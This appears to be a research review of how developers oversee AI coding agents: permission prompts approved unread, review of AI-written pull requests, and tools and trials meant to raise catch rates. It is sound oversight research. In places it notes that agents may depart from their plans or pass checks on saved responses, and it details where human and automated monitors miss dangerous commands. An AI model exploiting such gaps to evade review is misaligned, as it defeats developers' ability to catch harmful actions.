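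People who said they inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Asking whether people inspect diffs may identify careful reviewers better than asking whether they review "carefully", because it asks about a specific act rather than a judgement of themselves. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested 76 pairings of a review practice with an action type and found only six related. One of those six ran in an unexpected direction, with people who consulted documentation more likely to approve access to secrets without close review.

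Among people who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Everyone answered both questions at the same time, so the result doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Someone who approves commands unread is more likely to have an incident of their own to report, and people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, those who knew of incidents or worrying practices still had 2.8 times the odds of often approving actions without close review, but the adjustment didn't include how many prompts each person saw. The result doesn't support the hope that publicising incidents will make developers read prompts.

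The percentages also depend on who answered. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, so the respondents were not a random sample of developers, and 64% of them lived in the United States. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 from the LinkedIn and referral group because people had finished in under 13 minutes, when the typical pilot participant took 24. One of the last responses they removed contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like a chatbot wrote it. The screening probably improved the data, but people who rush through surveys may also rush through permission prompts. If so, the survey understates how common unread approvals are.

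Half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding agreed with this slightly more often (a correlation of 0.22). Fatigue could explain this, but so could difficult projects, where the code is hard to follow and the requests are hard to judge.

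### Stricter standards for AI-written changes

People say they are much stricter when they review pull requests. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
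|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Traces difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
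| Rewrites part of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

When Rahman and colleagues asked directly, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, 28% about the same and 11% less.

When AI had written a change, many more people said their own reasoning settled whether to approve it, but fewer said they traced its logic in their heads. Reasoning about difficult logic held the same place for AI-written and human-written changes when people ranked review activities by time spent. They also used about as many verification methods for each (2.9 and 3.0 on average). Running the code moved up the ranking for AI-written changes, from an average of 6.0 to 4.9 out of eight, and a reviewer can reason by running code as well as by reading it. Still, the answers show a clearer rise in the standard people set than in the amount of checking they do to meet it. The rankings can't show whether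 anyone spent more minutes on the review.

The questionnaire may have enlarged the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, and respondents knew that the study was comparing the two. Someone who has just reported high trust in a colleague's code may be inclined to answer differently about an AI's. The format did not affect everyone this way, though, since 35% reported at least as much initial trust in AI-written changes.

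People with strong views about AI-written code may also have been more likely to answer. The researchers collected 3,873 developers' email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn. Even if all the respondents came from the email list, they would be only about 6% of it.

### Who bears the cost

A change that takes an agent minutes to write can take a reviewer much longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how reviewers respond to this imbalance. It appears to use the same survey as Rahman and colleagues, since the recruitment, the 261 initial responses and the 239 participants all match. It therefore adds detail to their findings but doesn't independently confirm them.

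In one set of questions, respondents imagined changes that had passed all the automated checks and rated how likely they were to accept each without asking for more explanation.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
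| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for restructured code. For security code, hardly anyone would accept either version without explanation, so authorship could make little difference. The gaps are probably larger than the actual effect of authorship, because the question about AI-written code came second and asked specifically about extra explanation from a human.

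Most respondents said they would accept AI-written tests without further explanation. This is risky because other reviewers may later treat those tests as evidence that the code works. In the password example, the agent's tests tried a fresh link but not an expired one, so accepting them would make the missing expiry check harder for the next reviewer to find.

Since AI-written changes became common, 78% of respondents reported seeing more pull requests awaiting review. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about the effort involved, 43% described strain or frustration at having work pushed onto them. One called it unfair and unsustainable if a change "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

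Many reviewers now protect their time by setting conditions before they start. Two-thirds wanted the automated checks to pass first, and 57% wanted a clear description. They most often put off or skipped a change because its description was vague (65%), it was very large and not divided into parts (51%), or it altered behaviour without adding tests (51%).

Some of the strictness people report is therefore a refusal to start reviewing a change. This saves reviewers' time, but it filters out untidy changes rather than faulty ones. An agent can easily supply a clear description and passing tests, and the password change has both. Reviewers might send it back for its length, but splitting its 600 lines into four parts would not add the missing expiry check. Some respondents also require the person submitting the change to be able to explain and maintain it. That is harder to satisfy with generated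 text, and someone who has to explain how links expire may notice that the check is missing.

### The shortcuts people take

Interviews can reveal what people do when they carry out the checks they select from a list in questionnaires. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day, so they should have known the tools' weaknesses better than most people, but they still described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work.

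Several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One read the plan, objected to anything he disliked and otherwise ignored the steps: "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because an agent can depart from its plan.

Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said reviewing test results was easier than going through the code. Another argued that with perfect tests, nobody would need to look at the code. He recognised that people would then be fully responsible for the tests and for making sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. This shifts the work to the tests, since someone must still think of trying an expired link.

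Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's summary, or its stated reasons to see whether these matched its actions. For large pull requests, one developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through the code. A diagram can reveal a missing component, but if the agent has misunderstood the requirement, its diagram may repeat the mistake.

When developers worked with unfamiliar technology, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted he was no judge of Go. Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident if they agreed, though agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

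Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these habits are necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can examine everything an agent produces. That is a fair defence of skimming a small, low-risk change, but a weaker one of trusting the agent in areas developers don't know well, where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Singh and colleagues saw the same danger in their experiment with complex code.

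Some developers took no shortcuts, and some decided whether to take them based on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line because his colleagues made decisions that depended on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

These developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never deliberately looked at the reasoning on the screen, and the rest only glanced at it. A year later, 57% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, so habits may have changed as agents took on longer ones. But people who only glance at the screen occasionally could also truthfully choose that survey answer.

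People describe their decisions about permission prompts in similarly careful terms. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. Participants were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and more reluctant to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data or anything outside the task. They said their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many people keep to such boundaries but a sizeable minority do not, as 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

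Even a firm boundary works only if people can tell when an agent is about to cross it. Participants in the permission study understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as logs, changes and results, and were less sure what the agents did out of view.

### Why reported and measured checking differ

Developers' accounts of how they handle permission prompts largely match the measurements. Many say they approve actions without close review. Claude Code's records show that users approve nearly all prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. Developers' accounts of how they review code, however, conflict with the measurements. Most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents say they demand more evidence for AI-written changes, but participants in experiments missed many planted faults, and at the company that doubled its output, approvals without comment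 grew much faster than reviews with comments.

The surveys and the experiments involved different people, which could explain some of the gap. Nearly half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents had reviewed code for more than seven years, while Dissanayake and colleagues' sample was younger and included beginners. But most of Kaufman and Murali's participants were professional developers, and experience made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found both kinds of behaviour within one sample. Only 7% of their respondents said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others, while 64% often approved some type of action without reading it.

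People may also describe how they would like to review rather than how they actually do. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes such a gap in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, whose participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Records from the company that doubled its output suggest that the difference people report is real but exaggerated. AI-labelled pull requests there were no more likely than others to get a human review, but they drew slightly more human comments. That is some extra care, though less than one might expect from people who say they block uncertain AI-written changes more than twice as often.

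It also matters whose agent wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues asked about pull requests, where the reviewer can block the change and leave someone else to fix it. A developer supervising their own agent wants the task finished and has to deal with the consequences of every refusal. This could explain why people sound strict about pull requests and lax about permission prompts. It doesn't explain why participants missed faults in the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali, because they were judging code they hadn't asked an agent to write. In a team, someone who expects a strict reviewer may check their own agent's work lightly, but Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests in the GitHub projects they studied received no review.

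The evidence on code best fits the explanation that people make an extra effort, but often in the wrong place. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants nearly always did some extra checking and still missed most of the silent defects. Developers seem aware of the difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Reviewers who run more tests on the password change but never try an expired link can truthfully report stricter checking and still approve the change.

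Stricter rules for uncertain cases also help only when something makes the reviewer uncertain:

share of faulty changes stopped = share that raise doubt × share of doubts that the reviewer acts on

When part of a change remained uncertain, 75% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would block the change, request more evidence or consult another reviewer if a human had written it, and 89% said they would if an AI had. Suppose reviewers have doubts about 30% of faulty changes, and each of these responses always stops the fault. Reviewers would then stop about 23% of faulty human-written changes and 27% of faulty AI-written ones. Acting on every doubt would raise both figures only to 30%.

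Researchers could test whether reviewers overstate their checking or misdirect it by surveying a group of developers and then having them review changes with planted faults, varying only whether the code is labelled as written by a person or an AI. Reviewers who overstate their strictness should check both versions about equally. Those who misdirect their effort should spend longer and run more tests on the code labelled as AI-written, without catching more of its faults.

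## Trials of ways to make review catch more

If reviewers already make an extra effort but look in the wrong place, asking them to be more careful won't help much. A remedy has to change where they look or make them expect a fault. Most trials of such remedies have measured how long people took or whether they liked a new tool, and both can improve while people still miss the same faults. So far, the best evidence that a remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers comes from studies outside code review that forced people to stop and think.

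### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason when they might otherwise accept an answer out of habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to an AI's plans for writing tasks, traces it to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

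Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on 199 people in 2021. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it. This result is closer to evidence of a higher catch rate than anything the trials of newer tools have shown. The trial did not establish how much cognitive forcing would help with a 600-line diff, where the reviewer has to find the fault as well as doubt the answer.

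In the password task, a tool could hide the agent's summary until the developer had explained what happens when a customer opens a reset link after two hours. The developer would have to find the expiry check or try an old link, whereas ticking a box labelled "I have reviewed this change" would require neither. But a tool that could generate this question could also test an old link itself. In practice, the question would probably have to be more general, such as which requirement the code is most likely to break, and the developer would still have to think of expiry.

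These checks take time and can annoy reviewers. A 30-second question on each of 100 permission prompts takes 50 minutes, while asking it only on the five riskiest takes two and a half minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that in earlier research, people often found the versions that reduced overreliance most frustrating or cumbersome. Companies may therefore drop the most effective versions.

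The effect of forced steps also seems likely to wear off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forced step could improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. It adds that under an impossible deadline, such a step may leave people less time to reflect on the cases that matter most. If reviewers get used to forced questions the way people get used to security warnings, a question that never changes would lose its effect soonest.

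### Showing the evidence differently

Reviewers might catch more if the record of an agent's work were easier to search. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent can operate a web browser. The tool lists every action the agent takes, with summaries and screenshots.

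The first study showed how people miss errors in the ordinary record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

In the second study, people judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's actions, a "citation" summary linked short passages of text to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the impression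 a flowchart gives. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the specification's questions may have been easier. The specification also took the longest to use.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

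| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

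With the new interface, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers. They caught exactly as many wrong answers as they did with the ordinary record, though somewhat faster, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Low confidence gave some warning that an accepted answer might be wrong when people used the ordinary record, but not when they used the new interface.

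None of these results is firm, because the study had only twelve participants. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the time saved may be due to chance. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit for people with less time. Still, the design of the annotations gives a reason to expect false confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's own record, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the record listed it as met. In the password task, "links expire after one hour" would have a tick beside it.

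The new interface also took effort to learn, and several participants still found the amount of material overwhelming. Over time, users could easily end up just glancing at the ticks. One participant predicted that they would check only some of the requirements and be glad the rest were there.

The lists of assumptions may be more useful than the ticks, because they can reveal a decision that isn't in any plan or requirement. Participants in the second study praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. Writing such lists by hand is impractical, so some researchers are trying to automate them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* presents a method that groups related actions or pieces of code, keeps a link to the source of each, and passes the result to an AI monitor, which lists the choices that the user should verify.

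The researchers tested the method with eight AI models. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor was given only the part of each session before the objection. The two best models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, compared with 55% when they were given the raw record. In five case studies, OpenAI's Codex disclosed problems when it used the method that it had not disclosed without it. In one of these, a set of checks had passed by reusing saved responses, without ever sending a live request.

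These results show what a monitor can find, but not whether people act on its lists. A modest gain for the monitor could be lost if people skim. If a tool reports ten choices for every one that deserves attention, users are again looking for a rare target among harmless items, and would probably start to dismiss the list as they do familiar prompts.

### Choosing when to check

A person who checks an agent's work only at the end may have to undo much of it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that schedules earlier checks to save time. They first watched eight people use real agents. When the final result looked wrong, the participants typically scanned the history from the start to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

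The model uses four quantities: the chance that each step succeeds, the time to confirm a result, the time to inspect one step when searching for an error, and the time to redo a step. More frequent checks take more confirmation time but shorten the search for an error and leave less work to redo. The model works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

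In a hypothetical task of eight steps, confirming a result takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 2, and redoing one takes 20. One schedule has a single check at the end, and the other adds a check after step 4. If the agent errs at step 2, a person who checks only at the end needs 10 seconds to see that something is wrong, 4 to inspect two steps, 140 to have steps 2 to 8 redone, and 10 to confirm the new result, which is 164 seconds in total. The other totals are calculated the same way. All the totals leave out the first run and the time to explain the correction, which are the same under both schedules.

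| Where the agent errs | Check at the end only | Extra check after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 164 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Step 7 | 74 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Nowhere | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

If each of these errors occurs in 20% of tasks, the extra check saves time on average:

0.2 × 70 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 seconds

If each occurs in only 5% of tasks, the extra check costs 5.6 seconds on average, and the person should wait until the end.

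Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checks, a task took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less time. As in the example, the effect depended on when the error came. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the extra checks.

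Neither result measures the share of errors that people caught. Most participants (81%) agreed that the extra checks reduced errors, but the published results don't include a count of the errors people missed. In the model, a person who looks at a wrong result always recognises it, but even in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

Once a person approves a checkpoint, the model treats every earlier step as correct, so any later search starts after that point. Someone who misses a fault at the first checkpoint would be less likely to find it at the end than if there had been no checkpoint. The researchers also suggest that a tool could update its estimate of the agent's reliability from experience. If it counted unnoticed errors as successes, it would prompt for fewer checks when the person was missing the most errors.

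The time saved also depends on errors being common. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the session lasted about 15 minutes, so participants had no chance to get used to checkpoints where nothing was wrong. They spent 38% less time on each confirmation than on a single check at the end. This was because they had fewer steps to consider, which is a real advantage, but over a week the time per confirmation could also fall because people had stopped checking.

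Time is a poor guide to when to check an agent's work if one mistake can do lasting harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Checking the command that changes the shop's live database before it runs matters more than the review schedule.

### Sending attention to the risky parts

Selective review accepts that nobody will read everything and tries to spend the reading time where faults are likely. Whether it raises the catch rate depends on how well the tool guesses:

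catch rate = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₂

Here s is the share of faults in the highlighted parts, c₁ is the catch rate there, and c₂ is the catch rate elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer who reads everything with equal care catches 30% of faults. With highlighting, the same reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the highlighted parts and 5% of the rest. If the highlighted parts contain 80% of the faults, the overall catch rate rises to 49%. If they contain only 40%, it falls to 27%, which is worse than without the tool.

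Reviewers seem to follow such signals, since the developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tended to look at the code that the automated review flagged. The accuracy of the signals therefore matters, but the main proposals don't yet include measurements of it against real faults.

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, developed a layered workflow with the software company JetBrains. Seventeen practitioners listed the difficulties of reviewing an agent's changes across several files, and seven of them returned to sketch a better tool. In the resulting design, the reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, such as a diagram or a guided explanation. The reviewer then looks at each file, with risk ratings and an AI "judge" that marks possible problems with traffic lights. Finally, the reviewer goes through the code in "chunks", the smallest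 sets of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests.

Forty-three practitioners then watched an animated demonstration and answered a survey. They rated the three levels between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, with chunks the highest. While 63% expected to spend less effort on review than with their current tools, and 63% thought the tool would help them make better decisions about merging, none of them had used it to review anything. About a third had also taken part in the earlier workshops, so they were partly judging ideas they had helped to shape. (The researchers discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models.)

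In the practitioners' design, the risk ratings mark a line as risky if developers have rarely changed it. That could draw attention to an edit in old payment code, but new code has no history, and the missing expiry check has no line to highlight. The AI judge might flag the omission, or it might show a green light. Heander and colleagues recognise that the judge can be as opaque as the agent and want the interface to present its verdicts as probabilities. Reviewers would probably still learn to skip whatever is green, especially if it is usually fine.

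Companies are already building such tools. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes a system that reveals context in stages and directs reviewers to architectural decisions, security-sensitive edits and other higher-risk parts. Salesforce considers reduced scrutiny, rather than uniformly poor code, the main risk of AI-generated changes, but it is describing its own product. Other evidence is mainly about what developers prefer. Aealsteinsson, Magnusson and colleagues found in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* that developers generally preferred to let an AI lead the review when a pull request was large or unfamiliar. Those are the cases where developers are least able to tell what the AI has left out.

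Making changes smaller doesn't require predicting which ones are risky. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners gave limited size more weight as a reason to trust a change when an AI had written it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which indirectly supports keeping changes small. But none of these studies tested whether reviewers find more planted faults when a large agent-written change is split into parts. Splitting also takes work, and some changes are hard to split. If the database table, the email and the reset page depend on one another, much of the password-reset change could have to stay in one piece. Reviewers can also more easily miss a fault in how the smaller parts work together, and ten small approvals in a row may start to feel like permission prompts.

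Tools can also route permission requests by risk. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to ask for permission. It weighs 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the edit, its security sensitivity and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The agent carries out actions that seem safe without notifying the developer, adds a note when it carries out doubtful ones, and stops to ask only about the riskiest.

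The test covered 11 operations with simulated developers, and an AI model judged when the agent should have asked. It judged that the agent should have asked the cautious developer four times and the permissive one not at all. With the cautious developer, Hedwig made all four requests and two unnecessary ones, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, made two of the four. With the permissive developer, Hedwig still asked four times. The results show that Hedwig can reproduce a preference for caution, but the test was very small, and no real person had to read the requests and spot a bad one.

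A tool that learns from approvals can also learn from careless ones. In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, so the average user would meet that threshold, as would anyone who approves without reading. Unread approvals would then reduce the number of later requests. Shukla and colleagues limit the damage by letting developers set fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to the folder of production settings, which the software enforces whatever it has learned. An automated check can replace most of the prompts, but the protection then depends on the quality of the check.

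### Planting faults

Reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare, so one remedy is to add artificial ones. In airport X-ray screening, software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags, and a message immediately afterwards shows whether the screener spotted the weapon. Screeners see more targets than they would in passengers' bags alone, and the airport gets a running estimate of its catch rate.

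Researchers, including Dissanayake and colleagues, have often planted faults in code to measure how many of them people find. But no published trial seems to have used planted faults as a lasting remedy in ordinary human code review, given reviewers feedback, and measured whether they then caught more real faults. For permission prompts, the closest example is Anthropic's planted commands, which tested the people answering but weren't meant to improve their answers.

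The case for planting faults is therefore indirect. In Fleck and Mitroff's picture searches, people who couldn't correct their answers missed a smaller share of the tools when 10% of pictures contained one than when 2% did. If code review behaved the same way, a team whose agent gets 2 changes in 100 wrong would need to add about 9 faulty changes to every 100 to reach 10%, which would mean about 9% more to review. Hiding faults in changes already waiting for review would avoid the extra reading. Feedback might help as much as more frequent faults, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent defects after seeing which of their first solutions were wrong. Telling reviewers about a planted fault could also make them somewhat more careful, as a visible failure seems to do.

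Good planted faults are hard to make because, like silent defects, they must pass the existing tests. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a way to make them, although its purpose was to test AI monitors. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers made five small changes to how the code behaves, such as replacing an exact match with a looser comparison. The existing tests had to pass before and after each change, while a new test written for that change alone had to pass before it and fail after it. A team could use the same kind of test to confirm that a planted fault is gone before merging the code.

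That last step matters because a fault planted for training becomes a security hole if it reaches the released software, so the tool would have to block merging until it had removed every one. Colleagues may also resent spending an afternoon on a fault that somebody put there on purpose.

Planting faults also lets a team measure what share of them its reviewers catch, which it can't learn by asking reviewers how carefully they work. The estimate is rough unless the team plants many faults. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

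Over time, planting faults may help reviewers catch only the kinds that are planted often. If a team plants mostly reversed comparisons, its reviewers may get good at finding those but keep overlooking missing expiry checks, just as players of the luggage game found common items and missed the very rare ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of planted faults. Varying the faults, and basing them on real ones the team discovered late, should slow this decline.

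Test commands are easier to plant in permission prompts, because only the text on the screen has to change and nothing has to be removed afterwards. The exercise also still works if the developer guesses that a command is planted, since they should refuse it either way. The danger is that people start to treat every alarming command as a drill and stop caring how they answer. That would probably happen sooner if a tool planted a command in one of every ten prompts than in one of every hundred, but the lower rate would give developers much less practice.

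## How much safety human approval can provide

Human approval makes an agent safer only if people refuse harmful actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the permission prompts added little safety. Yet governments and companies often cite human approval as the reason an automated system is safe to use.

### Approval as reassurance

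Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that relying on human approval can itself do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms that governments use, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise officials' freedom to use their own judgement, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that any of these rules protects people. In the research he cites, officials and volunteers often accepted wrong advice from algorithms and overruled good advice.

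Such rules can also make matters worse, because an agency that promises human oversight faces fewer questions about whether its algorithm works well. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the decision. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

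A software company could assure customers that a developer approves every command, and then blame the developer when a command deletes a database.

Green's evidence on people's poor judgement applies less well to code review. A developer can run a test, whereas a judge can't check at the time whether a prediction about a defendant is correct. Mistaken refusals also do less harm. A judge who wrongly overrules advice to release someone keeps that person in jail, while a developer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute. Green also reports an exception to the general pattern, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

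His proposed remedy makes sense even if people have some ability to check algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A company could similarly test its developers by planting commands they should reject. If they stopped only one in seven, the company should decide what the agent may access or change as though there were no approval prompts.

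### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Green and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect people to lose skill and awareness when a machine takes over the work. They add that careless approvals could then make the agents harder to check. For example, a tired developer might approve a confident summary without reading the code, and the company that makes the agent might count the approval as a success. If the company trains new models on such approvals, it rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which tired developers will approve even faster.

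Mitchell and colleagues call this training cycle a potential one, and the evidence for it is uneven. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for a decline within a session, but evidence of lasting harm comes mostly from other kinds of work. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but it is hard to infer from this whether a developer can still review code after a year of using agents. Supervision doesn't always make people worse, either. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent defects in their second round, after seeing their earlier results.

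They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they reply, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is running. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their reply to people who expect better tools to solve the problem is more convincing. A clearer display can't give a reviewer missing expertise or make up for the fatigue of a long shift.

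Many of their proposals therefore concern how employers organise the work. They suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and an end to targets that reward quantity alone. They also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. Permission prompts rarely provide this separation, because the person who answers them is usually the one who wants the task finished.

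Another proposal is to watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay level, a possible sign of overtrust or fatigue. A developer who has learned to recognise safe commands would produce the same pattern, so it could only justify a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start changing their behaviour to score well on the measure.

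They are less opposed to automation than the slogan suggests. They want automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for the remaining decisions. They disagree with companies such as Anthropic mostly about which decisions need human judgement, and what the company owes the person who makes them.

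### A person behind an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A cautious company might want to keep the approval prompts too, so that a person approves whatever the automated check lets through.

In the tester study, human approval would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers stopped only 6 of those (about 5%), because the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 overall, so if their misses had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. In that case, a count of 6 or fewer would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

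| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester only | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check only | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, from the actual counts | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both, if misses were independent | about 953 | 90.5% |

Adding the tester raises the share by about half a percentage point. If misses had been independent, the increase would still have been only 1.5 points. The gain is small mainly because testers caught so little, and the overlap reduced it further.

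A tired reviewer would add even less. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts stopped about 5% of all dangerous commands. Testers in general found the dangerous commands that the check missed harder to catch. If tired testers had the same added difficulty with them, they would stop about 2% of those commands, or 2 of the 116.

Reviewing takes a lot of work because the reviewer still has to look at nearly every command. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer does as well as the average tester. About once every 17,500 commands, the reviewer would stop a dangerous one that the check had missed. Answering that many prompts at five seconds each would take 24 hours.

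Even this estimate may be too optimistic. The testers judged commands that no automated check had screened. A reviewer who knows that software has already passed a command has a reason to look less closely. The check would also reduce the share of dangerous commands the reviewer sees, from one in 100 to about one in 900 in the same example, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

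Asking the person about blocked commands instead would avoid that problem, because many of those commands would be dangerous. But it would also let the person override the check. Testers who didn't know about the blocks approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. A warning would presumably have made some of them reconsider. Anthropic removes the choice in some cases. The check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

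### What an expert might add

The calculation applies to paid testers who judged single commands in somebody else's project. They probably had much the same evidence as the automated check, which may be why both missed the same dangerous commands. A developer who knows the project can add more safety, but only if they know something that isn't in the information available to the software. For example, a developer who remembers that a shop's "test" database went live last week could stop a command that looks harmless to everyone else and passes the automated check.

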